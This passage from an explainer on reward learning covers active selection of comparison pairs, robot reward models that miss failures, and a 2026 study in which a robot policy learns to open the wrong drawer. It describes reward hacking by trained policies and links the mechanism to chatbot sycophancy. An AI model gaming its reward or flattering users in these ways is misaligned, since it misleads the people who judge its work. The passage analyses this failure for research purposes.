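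This doesn't contradict the 2017 result, because "online" had come to mean something else. Christiano and colleagues collected new judgements on new clips. *CroCo* used new answers but scored them with a frozen reward model, as in the failed Atari runs. New answers give a policy more opportunities to exploit the reward model's weaknesses, and in this experiment nobody was correcting them. An offline dataset limits the damage because the reward model scores each answer once, before the policy can adapt to the scoring. Online training with a frozen reward model may still work well if the model is good enough, so a single experiment with one reward model isn't conclusive.

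### Choosing which pairs to compare

Researchers also have to decide which behaviours to show the rater. A comparison is wasted if the reward model could have predicted the answer. In 2017, the software drew about ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed. Each reward model in the ensemble predicted the rater's choice, and the rater received the pairs on which the predictions differed most. For example, if three models gave one clip a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of being preferred, that pair took priority over one on which all three gave 70%.

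Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons for the pairs of clips on which their reward models disagreed most. They called this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. One possible reason is that reward models disagree most about unusual clips, so the training data no longer resembles what the policy normally does. Ibarz and colleagues tried the same method a year later, but it brought no improvement and slowed updates to the reward model, so they went back to random pairs.

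Roboticists who worked with simpler rewards had more success. If a reward is a weighted sum of a few features, such as speed and distance from obstacles, software can track how probable each set of weights is and calculate how much a question would narrow them down. Volume removal, which Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues introduced in 2017, picks the question guaranteed to eliminate the most probability, whichever answer the rater gives. Information gain instead measures how much the answer is expected to reveal about the weights.

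Volume removal and information gain can rate the same questions very differently. Suppose only two sets of weights are possible, both equally likely, and the rater follows the Bradley–Terry model. For one pair of runs, the rater would choose A with 90% probability under the first set of weights and 10% under the second. Either answer removes half the total probability. If the two runs are identical, the rater picks A half the time under both sets of weights, and either answer again removes half the probability. Volume removal therefore rates the two questions equally, although the second reveals nothing about the weights. Information gain is 0.53 bits for the first question and zero for the second.

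Bıyık helped develop the information gain method, and his own summary of the work, *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, reports that it made learning about ten times as data-efficient as earlier methods such as volume removal. The method also lets raters answer "about the same" and gives a rule for when to stop asking. However, the software has to solve an optimisation problem before every question. Bıyık's group later reduced this computation by choosing whole batches of questions that were both informative and different from one another, and extended the approach to rewards represented by neural networks.

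The early language papers dropped active selection. Ziegler and colleagues sampled four answers from the policy for each prompt and sent them to raters. Stiennon and colleagues mixed summaries from several sources, which gave the reward model a wider range of examples but didn't target pairs where its predictions were uncertain. An ensemble of reward models with billions of parameters would have been expensive, and the experience in Atari gave little reason to train one. The largest developers don't publish their full training recipes, so it is hard to know whether they now select pairs this way.

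### Why robots need to see more failures

Active selection saves the rater's time, but with robots, running a trial often takes more resources than rating it. Software can generate thousands of chatbot answers in parallel for raters to read straight away, whereas a robot has to carry out each attempt before anyone can judge it. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that this makes failures scarce in the data used to train reward models. Collecting them takes time and can damage equipment, and because most robot policies learn by imitation, researchers usually filter out the failures they do have.

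Tian and colleagues tested three reward models on videos from RoboArena, where people had scored several policies' attempts at the same task. ReWiND was trained on demonstrations and artificial failures, GVL used GPT-5 to estimate progress, and Robo-Dopamine was a vision-language model trained on progress labels. For picking up and placing objects, the models ranked 72% to 77% of pairs of attempts in the same order as the human scores, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement fell to the low or mid 60s for turning objects and pouring, and to between 52% and 62% for using tools.

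The models tended to reward apparent progress even when the robot made mistakes. In one video, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. It hit the bowl, but all three models continued to give high scores. In another, a robot spilled nuts beside the plate, and the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept going up.

Tian and colleagues tested whether adding examples of real failures to GVL's prompt would help. Written descriptions made little difference. Adding videos raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, where failures are easy to see, but not on harder ones. For those, GVL also needed an example of how the reward should change during a failed run. To get one, the researchers had GVL score pairs of runs ten times, kept a set of scores that agreed with the human preference, and used the scores for the worse run. This raised accuracy by about 10% on pouring and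 tool use. Since the examples came from the same tasks as the test, failures on one task might help less with another. The experiment changed only the prompt, so it doesn't show what training on a large collection of failures would achieve.

Cameras don't record force or touch, and some object that they therefore miss too much, but Tian and colleagues reply that people judged these runs well without feeling any forces either. Engineers can't check how often a reward model mistakes a failure for a success if it has seen only successes. This is a drawback of relying on reward models that report their uncertainty, which others might prefer because it would take less work than collecting failures.

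Such mistakes matter more once a policy trains on the scores. Lee and colleagues, who developed RoboReward, found that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt to open a drawer, even though the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut. According to *SOLE-R1* (2026), robots trained on scores from general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini mostly failed through reward hacking, earning high progress scores with little real success. The paper's own specialised reward model usually detected that the robot hadn't succeeded, but its scores were sometimes too flat or noisy for the policy to learn from.

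### The wrong drawer

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of reward hacking in which the true success rate rose, which makes the hacking harder to notice than when the rate falls. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already slightly open. Before training, it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%. The researchers then trained it with different rewards and tested some of the resulting policies on a physical robot arm.

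| Reward used for training | Simulation: change in success (points) | Simulation: change in wrong drawer (points) | Real robot: success | Real robot: wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer, frozen | +10.2 | +10.9 | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward, frozen | +5.9 | +11.6 | not tested | not tested |
| True completion, from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 | 20.0% | 10.0% |
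| Robometer with re-rendered video | +14.1 | +1.9 | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Robometer's scores reflected whether an attempt opened a drawer, but not whether it opened the one named in the instruction. Successes scored higher than attempts that opened the wrong drawer only 54% of the time. When the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores for opening the middle one. The success rate alone would not have revealed this problem because it looked satisfactory. A test of the reward model beforehand would also have looked good, since a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but most of those failures were attempts that achieved very little.

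The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, the starting point for DPO, explains why both successes and wrong-drawer runs became more common. It multiplies each run's probability by exp(score/β) and rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for the wrong drawer, which leaves about 0.18 for the other failures. If β = 0.5 and every run gets the average score for its kind, the multipliers are 3.6, 3.4 and 1.4. The formula then predicts that successes rise from 17% to 30% of runs and wrong drawers from 14% to 23%. The measured shares were 27% and 25%. An error can therefore become more common even if it scores lower than a success, as long as it scores higher than the average of the runs it can replace.

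Luo and colleagues used this rule to make predictions before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore another cube. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the wrong one replaced stacking the right one. When the other cube was nearly the same red, Robometer tended to score stacking from one of the two positions higher, whichever cube was there. The researchers predicted trouble when training used only this similar cube and put it in the higher-scoring position, and the share of wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69%. They predicted no trouble when the two cubes swapped places. They also predicted none when training sometimes used a blue cube instead of the similar one, because with blue, Robometer's score depended more on which cube the robot stacked than on its position. In both cases the share fell from 18% to zero.

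The same rule may explain why chatbots learn to flatter. According to Luo and colleagues, Shapira and colleagues (2026) derived the same condition for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and confirmed the predicted direction with best-of-n sampling. By this reasoning, a flattering answer can become more common even if raters prefer an honest one, as long as the flattering answer scores above the model's average.

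These experiments covered only two tasks and small policies trained for each, so they don't show how often a VLA model would learn the same mistake. Luo and colleagues also didn't test whether fresh comparisons would have corrected it. Instead, they repaired the reward by having the simulator move every object that the instruction didn't mention back to its starting place after each attempt, then render the video again. Opening the wrong drawer then scored 0.19 on average, below the 0.27 average for all attempts, and training no longer encouraged it.

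This repair works only where a simulator can redraw the scene. For training on a physical robot, Luo and colleagues suggest running the starting policy, having someone label the videos, and checking whether any kind of error scores higher than the runs it could replace. Their checks used 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 in a full training run. The check correctly predicted whether errors would spread in all nine of their studies, although in two of them they applied it only after training.
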